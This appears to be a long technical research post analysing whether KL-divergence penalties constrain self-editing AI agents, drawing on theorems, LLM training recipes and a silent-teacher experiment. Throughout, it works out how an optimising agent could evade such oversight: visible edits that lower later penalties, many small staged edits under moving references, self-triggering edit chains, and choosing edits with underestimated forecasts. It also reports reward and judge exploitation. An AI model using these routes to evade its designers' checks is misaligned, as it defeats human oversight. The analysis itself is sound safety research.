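Such evidence could come from running the base process many times. About 3 billion episodes without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion. Around 3,000 of those episodes would contain the edit and its aftermath. The designers could learn as much about π′ by installing it deliberately and running it 3,000 times. If π′ caused a disaster once in a thousand episodes, either method would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. Gillen made this objection in the thread on infrafunctions, where he argued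 that estimating how safe the base agent is requires running it often enough to sample its most dangerous behaviour. He left open whether there is some way to know without running it.

Recorded demonstrations are safer to collect but almost never contain the relevant cases. Carey's experiments used 901 recorded runs of a car-driving task, 3,835 of a hopping robot and 380 of a pinball game. If each run had a one-in-a-million chance of including a particular edit, the chance that any of the 5,116 runs included it would be about 0.5%. A recording of someone installing a program may also end long before the program stops running. A model trained on that recording would see the edit but would have to extrapolate any harm it causes later.

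Carey's results show how far actual performance can depart from a guarantee, even without self-edits. The quantilizers learned from sampled runs without access to the underlying distribution, and only approximated the policy the theorem describes. In all three tasks, they did better than agents trained purely on the stated reward. But only pinball met the theorem's condition, and there they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Their clearest gain over imitation was with the hopping robot at q = 1%, where the theorem gave no guarantee.

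The one-time price works better for frequent edits. Suppose an agent's ordinary work includes a routine update in one episode out of 100, so the update's surprisal is only 4.6 nats. The designers have followed 100,000 episodes to the end without a disaster, and about 1,000 of those include the update and its consequences. With 95% confidence, the base rate of disaster is below 3 in 100,000, so an agent that always updates causes a disaster in at most 0.3% of episodes.

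For the 150-nat edit, the designers would need about 4 × 10^68 episodes of the base process to be equally confident that disasters occur at most once per 1,000 edited episodes. They would have to examine or test π′ itself instead, and what they learned about its safety would be the same whether the edit had a surprisal of 15 nats or 1,500.

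## Does a frozen base policy go on charging after the edit?

Designers who can't test an edited policy thoroughly might rely on a frozen reference, because it should penalise unfamiliar behaviour for as long as that behaviour lasts. In the running example, the frozen reference adds 1,000 nats over the 1,000 steps after the edit. That figure assumes that β gives the later actions the same probabilities as it would have without the edit. The assumption is reasonable when β has no access to the edit, but it can fail badly when the edit is part of β's input text, even though β itself is unchanged.

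### Edits that the base policy can and cannot see

Suppose the agent changes its own weights, or the code that selects its actions. The frozen copy of β has separate weights and code, so its probabilities in any given situation stay the same. β's action probabilities are therefore modification-independent, and the edit can't lower the later penalty by changing them. Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent's beliefs and utility function also have this property.

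Many agents also keep instructions or memories in text files, which the software adds to the model's input at every step. The reference model usually gets the same input. In the sample code from Lambert's lecture, the agent generates a sequence of tokens, and the software runs both models on that sequence to compute each token's probability. The reference model's weights never change, but its input includes whatever the agent has written.

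If the file agent always deletes duplicates at once, it normally diverges from β by 2.30 nats per duplicate, because β deletes at once only 10% of the time. Suppose the agent adds a line to its instructions saying that the user wants duplicates deleted immediately, and that β, with this line in its input, deletes 90% of the time. Always deleting then diverges by only 0.11 nats per duplicate, while going back to always asking for permission would diverge by 2.30.

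The penalty now pulls towards the edited behaviour. If asking earned 1 unit of reward more than deleting, the best policy at λ = 1 would still delete 77% of the time. A stronger penalty would make this worse, because it keeps the agent closer to what β does with the new line in its input. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of how language models learn to exploit faulty rewards, found a related problem without any self-edits. In a setting where training was already reducing the exploitation, raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to the base model's mixture of good and bad answers, so it helps only if training would otherwise have led to a worse mixture.

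A visible edit also undermines the argument that a frozen reference never rewards self-modification. That argument holds only if the same behaviour gets the same later penalty with or without the edit. In the file example, the agent that makes the edit gets a lower penalty for each deletion, so after enough duplicates the total reduction makes up for the penalty on the edit itself.

### How quickly the penalty can fade

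A short calculation gives a limit on the later penalty. Suppose that β predicts actions by weighing several hypotheses about how the agent behaves, and that just after the edit it gives weight w to the hypothesis that all later actions will come from the edited policy π′. Whatever the other hypotheses predict, β's probability for any sequence of later actions is then at least w times the probability under π′. The total divergence of the later steps can't exceed

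ln(1/w),

however many steps there are.

In the running example, suppose π′ always takes an action that the unedited β takes 37% of the time, which gives the 1 nat per step assumed so far. If the π′ hypothesis starts with a weight w of 1%, the first step after the edit still diverges by 0.98 nats. But each action is evidence for that hypothesis, so its weight rises to 60% after five steps and 99.6% after ten. The divergence therefore falls to 0.29 nats on the sixth step and 0.003 on the eleventh. The total over all 1,000 steps is 4.6 nats, of which the first five steps contribute 4.1.

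| Weight β gives to π′ after the edit | Divergence of the 1,000 later steps | Total penalty at λ = 0.1 | Net result of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 nats | 115 units | −65 units |
| One in a million | 13.8 nats | 16.4 units | +33.6 units |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 15.5 units | +34.5 units |
| 50% | 0.7 nats | 15.1 units | +34.9 units |

Even with a weight w of one in a million, the agent's gain is within 1.4 units of the 35 it would get under a moving reference. The edit would stop being worth making only if w were below e^−350, or about 10^−152.

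The calculation also applies to hidden edits. A base policy that never sees the new weights or code may still see the agent's recent actions, which show that the behaviour has changed. If β gives a spontaneous switch to π′ a weight of one in a million, the later steps add at most 13.8 nats. The full 1,000 nats accrue only if β ignores the agent's earlier actions or gives such a switch practically no weight. Hiding the edit helps preserve the penalty, because the text of an edit can raise w from almost nothing to nearly one, but it doesn't guarantee that the penalty will last.

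The penalty lasts longer when β can't predict the new behaviour even after seeing plenty of it. Suppose an edit makes the agent much better at chess than β. After seeing the agent's games, β may assign more probability to strong moves in general without identifying the one the agent will play, so every move keeps some surprisal. A frozen β may therefore go on penalising skill it lacks, while odd but simple behaviour soon incurs almost no penalty. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter regretted the penalty on skill, writing that people might reasonably reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria even if some of the intermediate steps made no sense as things a person might do.

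### A theorem about unprecedented events

Real base policies don't come with a list of hypotheses and weights. Cohen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, analyse an idealised one that does. Their base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which has observed a trusted person and predicts what that person would do next. The agent's KL budget limits their worst-case divergence over the whole episode:

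KL(π‖β) = max over observations of Σ π(actions) ln [π(actions) / β(actions)],

where the sum runs over all sequences of actions to the end of the episode, and both policies receive the same observations.

The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every program for predicting the next symbol. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

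The theorem concerns an event E that occurs for the first time at some moment in the history. Take any goal U and any target value below the highest achievable one, judged by the agent's own model of the world. Some policy exceeds the target, and the proof shows that its divergence from the imitator over the rest of the episode is at most n bits, with

n = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d.

Here u is the target value multiplied by the probability of the history so far, and d is a constant that depends on the programming language. No term in the formula grows with the number of remaining steps, provided the descriptions stay short.

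The proof builds rivals to the programs that predict the person correctly.

1. Take any program s in the imitator's mixture.
2. Construct a second program s′ that checks whether E has happened. Until then it runs s. From then on it runs an optimiser for U and predicts that the person will do whatever the optimiser does. The number u tells the optimiser when it has searched long enough.
3. Apart from the code of s, the new program needs only descriptions of E, U and u and some fixed connecting code. It is at most n bits longer than s, so its starting weight is at least 2^−n times as large.
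4. Before E, the two programs make identical predictions. No observation so far can have favoured one over the other, and the ratio of their weights is unchanged when E occurs.
5. Every program in the mixture has a rival of this kind. The weights of all the programs add up to one, so the rivals together have a weight of at least 2^−n.
6. After E, all the rivals predict the optimiser's actions. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of those actions at least 2^−n times the probability that the optimiser gives it.

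The last step is the earlier calculation with w = 2^−n. A person's past behaviour contains no direct evidence of what they would do after an event that has never happened, and an open-minded imitator can't rule out a simple change of habits at that point. A reward-maximising agent can exploit the small probability the imitator assigns to such a change, even if the person would never have behaved that way.

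The bound in the last step holds for each sequence of actions separately, so a density-ratio cap of 2^n would allow the same policy. The cap's guarantee still holds, but it is only relative to the base policy, which here is an imitator that gives the optimiser's behaviour a probability of at least 2^−n. The cap protects designers only if the probability of disaster under the imitator is much lower than 2^−n.

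### How a self-edit can supply the event

An agent with a KL budget could wait for an unprecedented event. By the chain rule, imitating β in the meantime uses none of the budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events keep occurring for the first time, so waiting can work. Reaching step one billion is an example, since it can happen only once and takes few bits to describe. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows without limit over time, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

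A visible self-edit removes the need to wait. "The instruction file has changed" is a short description, and if the file has never changed before, the edit is itself an unprecedented event. If the edit states the agent's new goal, the rival program s′ can be shorter still, because it can take the goal from the history and needs only a pointer to the file instead of a full description of U. The published proof doesn't cover this case, but its third step works the same way with the shorter program.

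The total is then the surprisal of the edit plus at most n bits for everything afterwards. In the running example, the agent gains from editing as long as the later steps add less than 350 nats, which is 505 bits or about 63 bytes. If the agent had 10,000 steps left, with the same advantage on each, n could be as large as 875 bytes. The theorem doesn't give a value for d, and code for an optimiser might take up more than 63 bytes, so the theorem doesn't prove that the agent would gain over 1,000 steps. But for any fixed n, the agent gains from editing if the episode is long enough.

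Earlier edits can weaken the effect. If the trusted person has often changed the instruction file and then carried on normally, every rival program that predicted a switch at the first change has been wrong and lost weight. The agent would then need a different event, such as the first edit to contain a particular word. Describing that event takes a few more bits, so ordinary edits in the record raise the later penalty but don't restore it to 1,000 nats.

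No language model carries out Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute, but Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if even such a reasoner is an unreliable base policy, designers should be wary as real predictors come closer to it. A better imitator doesn't obviously help, because the failure comes from possibilities that the imitator is right not to exclude. They propose instead a pessimistic base policy that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

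### The teacher who says nothing

The same paper's simulated-teacher experiment tested whether a reinforcement learner can steer a real language model into simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the base policy. The base policy was the open model Mixtral-8x7B, and a second copy of it wrote the student's replies. A small classifier, DistilBERT, rated the sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1 to set the teacher's reward.

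The agent was a small network with a single trained layer, whose outputs adjusted Mixtral's scores for the next token. Another output set the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on that token. After each token, the software deducted from the budget the log of the ratio of the agent's probability to Mixtral's. Training ran for 6 million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million.

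Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. That is defensible in a study of strong optimisers, but it means the results describe only successful training runs.

A large share of the total divergence came in the first few empty turns, as the agents settled into silence. Mixtral's weights never changed, so the penalty later fell entirely because of the text in its input.

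In a second test, the researchers retrained the agents for 3 million steps on episodes of 512 tokens instead of 256 without increasing the budgets, which halved the average divergence available per token. Silence was about equally frequent with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, although one might expect the lower average to keep the agents closer to Mixtral. The longer episodes gave the agents more time to behave in the new way after the initial switch.

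The researchers also asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| Comparison | First agent's teaching is better | First agent is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent and base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
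| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

By this measure, a larger budget made the teaching worse and the behaviour simpler. The intervals are about as wide as 300 independent comparisons would give, but the transcripts came from only three trained agents per budget, so the intervals are a poor guide to how much a new training run might differ. GPT-3.5-turbo was also a fairly weak judge, and its judgments of which teaching is better may not match a person's. Measuring the silence doesn't require a judge, because anyone can count empty turns.

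Cohen and colleagues suspect that the agents had moved much further from real people than from Mixtral. They found it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you." KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so an agent can be close to an imitator that is close to people and still be far from people. But their estimate is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which they did not examine.

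### How much of this applies to self-editing agents

No agent in the experiment modified itself. The trained network stayed the same throughout an episode, and only the transcript changed. This resembles an edit to a prompt or a memory file, because the agent's text altered the base policy's later probabilities. It doesn't resemble a hidden change to weights or code, although a base policy that takes the agent's recent actions as input could adapt to them in the same way after such a change.

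The network's design may also have encouraged the agent to use its KL budget early. Before training, the output that controls the budget was set to use one sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token. An agent that kept to that fraction would use 96% of its budget within 50 tokens. Training could change the fraction, so this doesn't show that the pattern is an artefact, but testing a different starting fraction would have been a useful check. Silence in later turns adds little KL divergence whatever the starting fraction, because Mixtral itself gives silence a high probability there.

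Cohen and colleagues are careful about how they link the experiment to their theorem. The proof relies on policies with nearly maximal reward having short descriptions, which they do because "maximise this reward" is a short description. Silence probably earned the highest reward available, but it is simple for an unrelated reason. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour at a small KL penalty, but leaves open whether sophisticated optimisation would incur as small a penalty with a real model.

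Nobody seems to have published a replication. The closest independent evidence is in *Sparse but Critical*, which found that a language model still agreed with its base model at most token positions after training. This was true even with DAPO, a training method that has no KL penalty, so the penalty is not needed to produce this pattern. The study also found that inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's text gradually recovered the gains from training, while inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's text removed them.

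Those results fit the idea that a few unusual tokens can redirect everything after them, even if the base model would have produced most of the later tokens itself given those few. But training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. An edit that installs a program unlike anything β would produce might lead to a much larger penalty on later steps.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the usual penalty with a frozen reference in a different setting. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge that was easy to fool, using penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar exploitation at every coefficient. This is further evidence that a frozen reference doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour, but the study doesn't show whether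 the penalty faded during each response or was too weak from the start.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which differ slightly from ordinary ones yet make a classifier fail. The reader suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, for example by applying the KL penalty to a summary of the episode as well as to its tokens. A summary of an episode full of silence would probably look strange. However, because a summary is a function of the text, the KL divergence between summaries of the agent's episodes and summaries of β's can't exceed the divergence between the episodes themselves. The check could reveal more only with a different reference, such as a person's view of a normal lesson. The reader similarly expected a penalty towards the true base policy to work at every scale automatically.

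*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with this one, uses the same uncertainty about new situations to make an agent more cautious. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

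They prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that its own optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. If "the agent's instruction file has changed" is simple enough, the agent would leave the first such edit to a mentor. This design has no KL penalty, so a base policy that adapts to the edit can't weaken it. But the result is purely theoretical and, like the theorem about imitators, concerns a reasoner that no computer can run. It also covers only the first event of each kind, so once a mentor has edited the file, even for a good reason, the agent may make the next such edit itself.

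## What happens if the reference is updated after every edit?

An agent that can edit itself once can usually do so again. Designers might apply the moving reference repeatedly, approving each new version and making it the reference for the next. The software then compares each edit only with the policy just before it. KL divergence doesn't add up across these steps, so the penalties for many small edits can total an arbitrarily small fraction of the penalty for making the whole change at once.

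### Small divergences that don't add up

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Cohen and colleagues prove in two lines that KL divergence has no such property. To put their example in terms of the file agent, suppose that a trusted person never deletes a duplicate without asking, that an imitation of this person does so once in 200 times, and that the agent copies the imitation exactly. Then

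KL(agent‖imitation) = 0 nats, and KL(person‖imitation) = −ln 0.995 = 0.005 nats,

but KL(agent‖person) is infinite.

The agent and the person are both very close to the imitator, yet the agent sometimes does something the person never does. The construction works for any limit above zero. Cohen and colleagues add that training an imitator can usually be expected to reduce only the person's divergence from the imitator, which is 0.005 nats here.

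In a chain of edits, every penalty measures the new policy's divergence from its predecessor. If the agent has a finite number of possible actions and each of these divergences is finite, the last policy's divergence from the first is also finite. A finite divergence means that the new policy takes only actions its predecessor could take, so the last policy takes only actions that were possible under the first. The last policy's divergence from the first can still be far larger than the sum of the divergences at each step.

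The clearest case is an action that consists of a single number, such as a steering angle, which the base policy draws from a normal distribution. If an edit moves the average by d standard deviations and changes nothing else, the divergence of the new policy from the old one is

KL = d²/2.

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations therefore has a divergence of 0.02 nats. Someone who saw one action and had to guess which of the two policies had produced it would be right only 54% of the time. After 100 such shifts in the same direction, the average has moved by 20 standard deviations, and the policy's divergence from the original is 200 nats, although the 100 separate divergences add up to only 2 nats.

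| Number of equal shifts | Size of each shift | Divergence of each shift | Sum of the divergences | Final policy's divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 standard deviations | 200 nats | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| 10 | 2 standard deviations | 2 nats | 20 nats | 200 nats |
| 100 | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.02 nats | 2 nats | 200 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.02 standard deviations | 0.0002 nats | 0.2 nats | 200 nats |

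Halving the size of each shift divides its divergence by four but only doubles the number of shifts, so the sum halves. With enough small edits, the agent can move any distance from its starting policy with almost no penalty. In the table, the agent makes one decision under each new policy before the reference is updated. If it makes ten decisions before each update, the sums are ten times as large, but they still shrink as the shifts get smaller.

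The probability of a self-edit can rise in stages too. The 150-nat edit in the running example incurs a penalty of 15 units if made in one step. Suppose instead that the agent first moves to a policy that makes the edit 1% of the time. This policy departs from β by about 145 nats when it makes the edit, but that happens only one time in 100, so the average divergence is 1.44 nats. The designers now adopt this policy as the reference. Going from 1% to certainty adds ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The two stages total 6.05 nats, a penalty of about 0.6 units. Splitting the rise into 100 well-chosen stages would bring the total below 0.1 nats.

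A density-ratio cap doesn't have this defect, because the designers can work out the overall limit from the limits on each edit. If each edit can at most double the probability of any outcome, then n edits can multiply it by at most 2^n. That limit may not be reassuring, since 100 doublings allow a factor of about 10^30.

### Chains in which only the first edit has a price

Self-edits have a further way of avoiding the penalty, which needs no small steps. Write π₁ for the policy that the first edit installs, π₂ for the policy that the second installs, and so on. Under a moving reference the agent's divergence after the first edit is zero, whatever it does. A stricter designer might therefore penalise each edit individually, by its surprisal under the policy in force when the agent makes it:

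−ln β(edit 1) − ln π₁(edit 2) − ln π₂(edit 3) − …

But the first edit can install a policy that is certain to make the second, the second can install one that is certain to make the third, and so on. Every term after the first is then −ln 1, which is zero. Suppose each of ten such edits has a surprisal of 150 nats under β, and earlier edits don't make later ones more likely under β. With a frozen reference, the edits alone add up to 1,500 nats, or 150 units of reward. Under the stricter rule, they still add up to only 150 nats, or 15 units.

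The first edit doesn't have to contain the later ones. The 8-token command described earlier, with a surprisal of 40 nats, could load a program that searches for profitable edits and applies any it finds. The tenth policy would then depend on what the search found, and the only probability from β in the total would be that of typing the command.

The stricter rule works when the agent departs from each policy in turn. If π₁ would make the second edit once in 1,000 opportunities and the agent makes it every time, the second edit adds 6.9 nats to the penalty. By the chain rule, the penalties for all the edits then sum to the surprisal of the whole chain under the base process, in which β acts first and every policy it installs acts afterwards. This total is complete, so the shortfall comes entirely from edits that make later edits more likely.

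If the later edits follow automatically from the first, the safety bound from the base process holds for a chain of any length, where p is β's probability of making the first edit. But the base cost then includes the effects of every later policy, and designers who stopped testing π₁ before it edited itself would have learned nothing about π₁₀.

### An allowance for each change

Designers could respond by limiting how far the policy may move with each change. In a discussion of this idea under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why advanced AI might be deadly, one commenter argued that deploying a system gradually, with rising stakes, is much safer than giving it an unprecedented, high-stakes task right away. For example, developers could slowly increase how much work the system does without close supervision, or how much KL divergence they allow between a new policy and one they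 know to be safe.

The other commenter agreed that the gradual approach would be safer but wasn't sure it would be available. They restated the KL proposal as a budget for each change to the system's policy, and worried that this would work against a "stochastic attacker" but not an "optimizing attacker". Every safe policy might have an unsafe one within a reasonable KL divergence of it, because a small part of a policy can make it dangerous.

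In the running example, a random change would probably spread the allowance of 4 nats roughly evenly over the 1,000 decisions. Each would get about 0.004 nats, which is too little to change any of them noticeably. An optimiser can put all 4 nats into one decision, which is enough to make the policy always take an action that it used to take 1.8% of the time.

If the reference is updated after each change, two changes are enough to make the 150-nat edit certain. The first raises its probability from e^−150 to 1.8%, using 2.7 nats of the 4-nat allowance, and the second raises it from 1.8% to certainty, using all 4 nats. Even with an allowance of 0.1 nats per change, eight changes are enough.

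The objection is convincing against a KL allowance on its own. The original proposal also required the comparison policy to be known to be safe, which presumably means that someone has tested it. After the first 4-nat change, the agent makes the edit in 1.8% of episodes, so a 300-episode trial would have a 99.6% chance of catching it. With the 0.1-nat allowance, the same trial would probably miss the edit after the first change, when its probability is 0.07%, but would almost certainly catch it after the second, when its probability is 3.4%. Tests between changes can therefore stop this chain if the agent behaves in the tests as it would in use, which would not be true if, for example, it edited itself only in long episodes and the tests used short ones.

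Small steps give the agent an advantage only if each approved version replaces the last one as the reference. If the designers keep measuring from the original safe policy and raise the limit slowly, an agent that moves 20 standard deviations still needs the full 200 nats. The proposal's wording fits either reading, but the objection describes a budget for each change.

### Resets in language-model training

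Some reinforcement learning runs on language models already update the reference. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a run on a 32-billion-parameter model that used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

*Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, used a coefficient of 0.0001 and reset the reference when scores on held-out tasks fell or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule. The first run ended in instability and falling scores. The team then reset the reference, restarted the optimiser (which turns gradients into weight changes) and continued with the same settings, and scores rose again. This is the paper's clearest evidence for resets, although it doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the restarted optimiser. Later resets also came with other changes,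 such as to the training data, the reward or the number of answers sampled per question.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, describes a method called ProRL that uses the same remedy. According to the survey, training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

A more recent example is *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which gradually moves a model's reasoning into another language. Late in training, when nearly all the reasoning has to be in the new language, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. Removing both steps together lowered performance substantially, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reset alone contributed.

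In theory, one reset has the same effect as halving λ. Ackermann and colleagues give the general rule that k stages have the same effect as dividing λ by k, if every stage of training reaches its best policy. After five stages at λ = 1, the file agent would delete duplicates at once 94% of the time.

The same formula applies to a self-edit that has a surprisal of 150 nats, brings 1 unit of reward and causes no later divergence. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 15 times the reward, and the best policy after one stage has log-odds of −140 for making the edit. Each further stage adds 10. The odds are even after 15 stages, and after 16 the agent makes the edit more than 99.99% of the time, although the reward is still 1 unit.

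Real training wouldn't find this edit, because training reinforces only what the agent tries, and an agent almost never tries an action with a probability of e^−140. The calculation is more realistic for an edit that the base policy makes once in 1,000 episodes. The agent tries that edit often enough for training to reinforce it, and each reset of the reference lets its probability grow again from the new level.

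The experiments also show that the formula is incomplete. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and used a separate, stronger reward model as a proxy for human preferences. By that measure, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference. For one larger model, the two methods were about equal, at 82.0% and 82.5%. On the smaller model, no fixed coefficient they tried matched the resets, and neither did a schedule that weakened the penalty at the rate implied by the formula.

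Resetting the reference can therefore make a model better at its intended task than a weaker penalty would, at least when the faults are in a learned reward model. None of this evidence tests whether rare, dangerous actions stay rare.

The coefficients in these recipes are also so small that a reset hardly changes the penalty for an edit. At 0.001, the penalty for 150 nats is 0.15 units of reward, and at 0.0001 it is 0.015 units. In *Scaling Up RL*, a correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 unit. The comparison is rough because the training method rescales rewards, but it suggests that a penalty this small would not deter a useful edit even with a frozen reference.

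### Recipes without a penalty

Engineers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University left the KL term out of their training system, *DAPO* (2025), arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. DAPO scored 50 points on a mathematics competition benchmark, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run, the one with resets every 400 steps. This comparison doesn't test the penalty, because DAPO also introduced several other techniques and the published breakdown of its gains doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the KL term.

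*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists several more recipes without the KL penalty. When one project, Skywork-OR1, compared training with and without the penalty, the penalty pulled the model back towards the reference until the divergence was close to zero and progress stopped. Two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and still reported large improvements.

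When the KL coefficient is zero, the objective depends only on expected reward and not on the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A self-edit then incurs no KL penalty. The trained model may still stay fairly close to its starting point. Lambert cites a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to arrive at those with a small KL divergence from the original model. This tendency does not limit how far the model can move.

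Recipes without a KL penalty usually still limit how far the policy moves in one update. DAPO does this by clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% over its value in the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. That policy changes with every batch, so it is another moving reference. Even if 28% were a strict limit, a token with a base probability of e^−5 (0.67%), like those in the running example, could reach near certainty in 21 batches, and a token with a probability of one in a million could do so in 56. The actual change can exceed 28%, because updates aimed at one token also change the probabilities of others.

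The purpose of these limits has also changed. Lambert explains that tool-using agents now work through episodes of 20 or more turns, often while training is changing the weights, and that the software generating their answers differs slightly from the software training them. The policy in training can therefore drift from the policy that produced its data. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five.

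Newer methods, such as DPPO and those in the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes, ignore tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. This keeps the learning signal accurate, but it doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original, because the comparison is always with a very recent version.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the reference frozen and proposes a penalty that compares the model with it only on answers that a program has verified as correct. The penalty reverses the usual KL direction by averaging over the reference's correct answers instead of the model's, so it is large when the model stops giving correct answers that the reference gives.

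That suits its purpose of preserving abilities, but it would hardly register a new behaviour. If an agent makes the 150-nat edit half the time and otherwise acts like β, and the verifier accepts everything it does, the usual divergence is 74.3 nats. The reversed divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the agent still does everything β does, half as often. If the verifier rejected the edited episodes, they would drop out of the comparison.

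### Edits made after training

None of these penalties applies to an edit that an agent makes after deployment. The KL term is used to compute weight updates during training, and the software that runs a deployed agent normally has no reference model to compare it with and no reward to subtract a penalty from. An agent trained with a strong penalty could therefore rewrite its own instruction file during a customer's task without being penalized, whether the reference in training was frozen or moving.

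Training still has an indirect effect, because it shaped the agent's action probabilities. If the penalty kept the agent close to a base policy that almost never edits itself, the agent will rarely edit itself in familiar situations. But once it does, the new instructions change its later action probabilities, and no further training moves them back.

To penalise or limit edits during deployment, designers would have to run the reference alongside the agent and deduct from a budget as it acts. Anchored decoding does this for text to limit the copying of copyrighted books. The approach requires designers to control the software that tracks the budget, because an agent that can edit that software can remove the limit.

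Self-improving systems tend to judge edits by their results. Checks such as the embodied agent's confirmation run and the validation rule of Cai and colleagues can reject an edit that makes the agent worse at its tasks, but they don't measure how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the original version's. An edit that improved the score by unfamiliar means would therefore pass.

Small losses can also accumulate under a test of this kind. With 256 tasks, as in the embodied agent's confirmation run, and a success rate near 50%, chance moves the measured rate by about 3 percentage points, so a version that is one point worse can easily appear better. Twenty such mistakes would lower the true rate by 20 points. Unlike KL divergences, these losses simply add up, and comparing the newest version directly with the first would reveal them.

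An edit made during deployment may also carry over into later training. If engineers continue training from the edited agent and use a snapshot of it as the reference, the KL penalty will measure divergence from the edited behaviour, so it will penalise the agent for returning to what it did before.

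## Which accounting rules would charge for what the edit leads to?

A KL penalty against a moving reference never applies to what the edited policy does later, and one against a frozen reference may soon stop applying if β's inputs include the edit or the behaviour that follows it. Designers could instead add up the later divergence in advance, compare the states the agent reaches, use a base policy that rules out doubtful actions, or have the agent assume the worst outcome in unfamiliar situations.

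### Charging for the whole future in advance

Suppose the software deducts the whole frozen-reference penalty at the moment of the edit, including the expected divergence of every later step, and nothing afterwards. In the running example, the penalty is still 115 units, so the edit again loses 65 units.

A far-sighted agent with a frozen reference already counts later penalties when it values the edit. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a paper on learning by imitation, gives the standard recursion, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and the next state's value is already net of the penalties that will follow. Editing therefore has a long-term value 50 units below that of carrying on, before the penalty for the edit itself. The best policy's log-odds of editing are −150 − 50/0.1 = −650, compared with +350 under a moving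 reference.

The same paper proves that any policy falls short of the best policy by λ times its expected total divergence from the best policy. An agent that always makes the edit diverges from the best policy by 650 nats, so its loss is again 0.1 × 650 = 65 units.

The timing of the charges matters when later ones might never be applied. An edit that sets λ to zero, or hands control to a program outside the accounting, avoids later penalties but not one already deducted. Timing also matters under a fixed budget. With a budget of 200 nats, an agent charged at each step can make the 150-nat edit and follow π′ for 50 more steps before the software must force it back to β. If the software reserves the whole 1,150 nats in advance, it refuses the edit.

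However, someone has to forecast what π′ will do, which is difficult. Designers could run a copy of the edited agent in a simulation and average its divergence from β, but π′ may learn from experience or edit itself again, so the simulation would have to include its successors too. Designers must also decide what input β gets during the forecast. If that input includes the edit, the forecast divergence could shrink to the 4.6 nats calculated earlier for a base policy that quickly recognises π′.

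An agent that can choose among many edits will also tend to find the ones whose forecasts are too low. The edit in the running example becomes worthwhile if the forecast for the later steps falls below 350 nats. Suppose the agent has 1,000 candidate edits like it, each with a true later divergence of 1,000 nats, and the forecasting errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 nats. Each forecast has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of falling below 350 nats, but the chance that at least one of them does is 44%.

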